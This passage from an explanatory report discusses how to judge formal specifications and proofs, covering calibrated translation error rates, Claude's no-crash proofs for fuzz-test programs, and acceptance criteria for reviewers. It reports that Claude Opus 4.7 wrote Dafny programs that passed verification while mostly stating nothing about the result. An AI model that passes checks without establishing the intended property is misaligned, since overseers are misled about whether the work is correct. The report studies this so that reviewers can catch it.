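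Agreement among the five translations is, on its own, weak evidence that they are correct. In signal temporal logic, 37.5% of the translations were wrong even when the samples agreed.

The guarantee also depends on new instructions resembling those used for calibration. Wang and colleagues calibrated the system on instructions of one difficulty level and tested it on another, with a filter that rejects unusual instructions. Five of the six combinations stayed within the 10% budget, but the sixth reached 15.1%. In the same experiment, two of the three cases where the level stayed the same also exceeded the budget, at 11.0% and 13.7%, although both had been below 10% in the main experiment. A result counts as wrong if it differs from the benchmark's reference, so the guarantee covers the owner's intention only if the references express it.

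### What remains to be done when proofs are cheap

Anthropic's project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved properties of 123 software libraries, shows how much easier proofs have become to produce. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs, an average of about 750,000 lines each. Nobody has to read these lines, because a program checks them.

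People have to read the theorem statements. Each theorem is about a single-threaded test program built from a library, compiled, and run in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It proves that on any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The theorem doesn't cover larger inputs, functions that the test program never calls, or errors that occur when two threads use the library at once. A program could also satisfy the theorem and still give wrong answers, for example if an image library turned every file into a black picture.

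Choosing properties took little work in this project. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on generated inputs, so the test programs already existed. "Does not crash" also means the same thing for every library, whereas "stops when the alarm sounds" took four drafts for one robot. The project is therefore direct evidence that proofs now take little effort, but only indirect evidence that choosing the property is now the main work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues explicitly that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of abstraction. Tolmach and Klaus's firm sells verification services and may benefit from this claim, but Chlipala starts from the same concern in arguing for reducing the number of specifications that people must trust.

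Vempaty and colleagues show that programs can pass verification without any statement of what the result should be, if nobody requires one. They reproduced a published method in which a language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes programs for the verifier Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs written for 164 short programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement about the result, and only 1.9% referred to a predicate from a separate specification. For the rest, Dafny had mostly established basic facts, such as that the program terminates. The example in the model's instructions also lacked a statement about the result, so the model was following its instructions.

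A reference to a specification doesn't guarantee that the specification is right. Every verified program in Vempaty and colleagues' system has such a reference, yet 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A reviewer should therefore ask which property the proof establishes before asking what share of programs passed.

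### Acceptance criteria for a reviewer

The reviewer should first get a short, plain-language statement of what the specification covers and assumes, as specific as "inputs under 64 MB". The measurements below then show whether the specification is good enough and, if not, whether its level of detail is the problem.

| What to measure | On which data | What reopens the choice of level |
|---|---|---|
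| False alarms and misses, using correct labels | Traces that the owner has judged and the formula's writer has not seen, many of them near the boundary | Two traces with the same record but opposite verdicts |
| How often each condition in the rule is true | The model and logs from actual use | A condition that never holds because the model leaves out its cause |
| Which deliberate faults the rule detects | Altered models, with faults chosen by someone other than the writer | A serious fault that changes none of the predicates |
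| Errors in each predicate | Runs of the controller that will go into service, including its apparent successes | So many errors that a coarser predicate would give better verdicts |
| Computing time and unfinished checks | The full model, with a time limit fixed in advance | No answer within the limit after removing irrelevant details |

The owner should set separate limits for false alarms and misses before seeing the results, and estimate both at the rate of violations expected in service. The number of traces limits what the reviewer can conclude. By the 3/n rule, a formula that catches all of 30 independently chosen violations could still miss about 10% of violations in service.

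If a formula gives wrong verdicts, but traces with the same predicate values always deserve the same verdict, the author can keep the predicates and revise the formula, for instance using labelled runs.

The reviewer should repeat the measurements after any change that could affect them, such as retraining the controller, replacing a sensor, moving to a new site, using a predicate in another rule or giving a software agent a new tool. For example, if an agent that could only delete files gains a tool that overwrites them, the rule "back up before deleting" no longer protects the user's data, even though the rule and its proof are unchanged.
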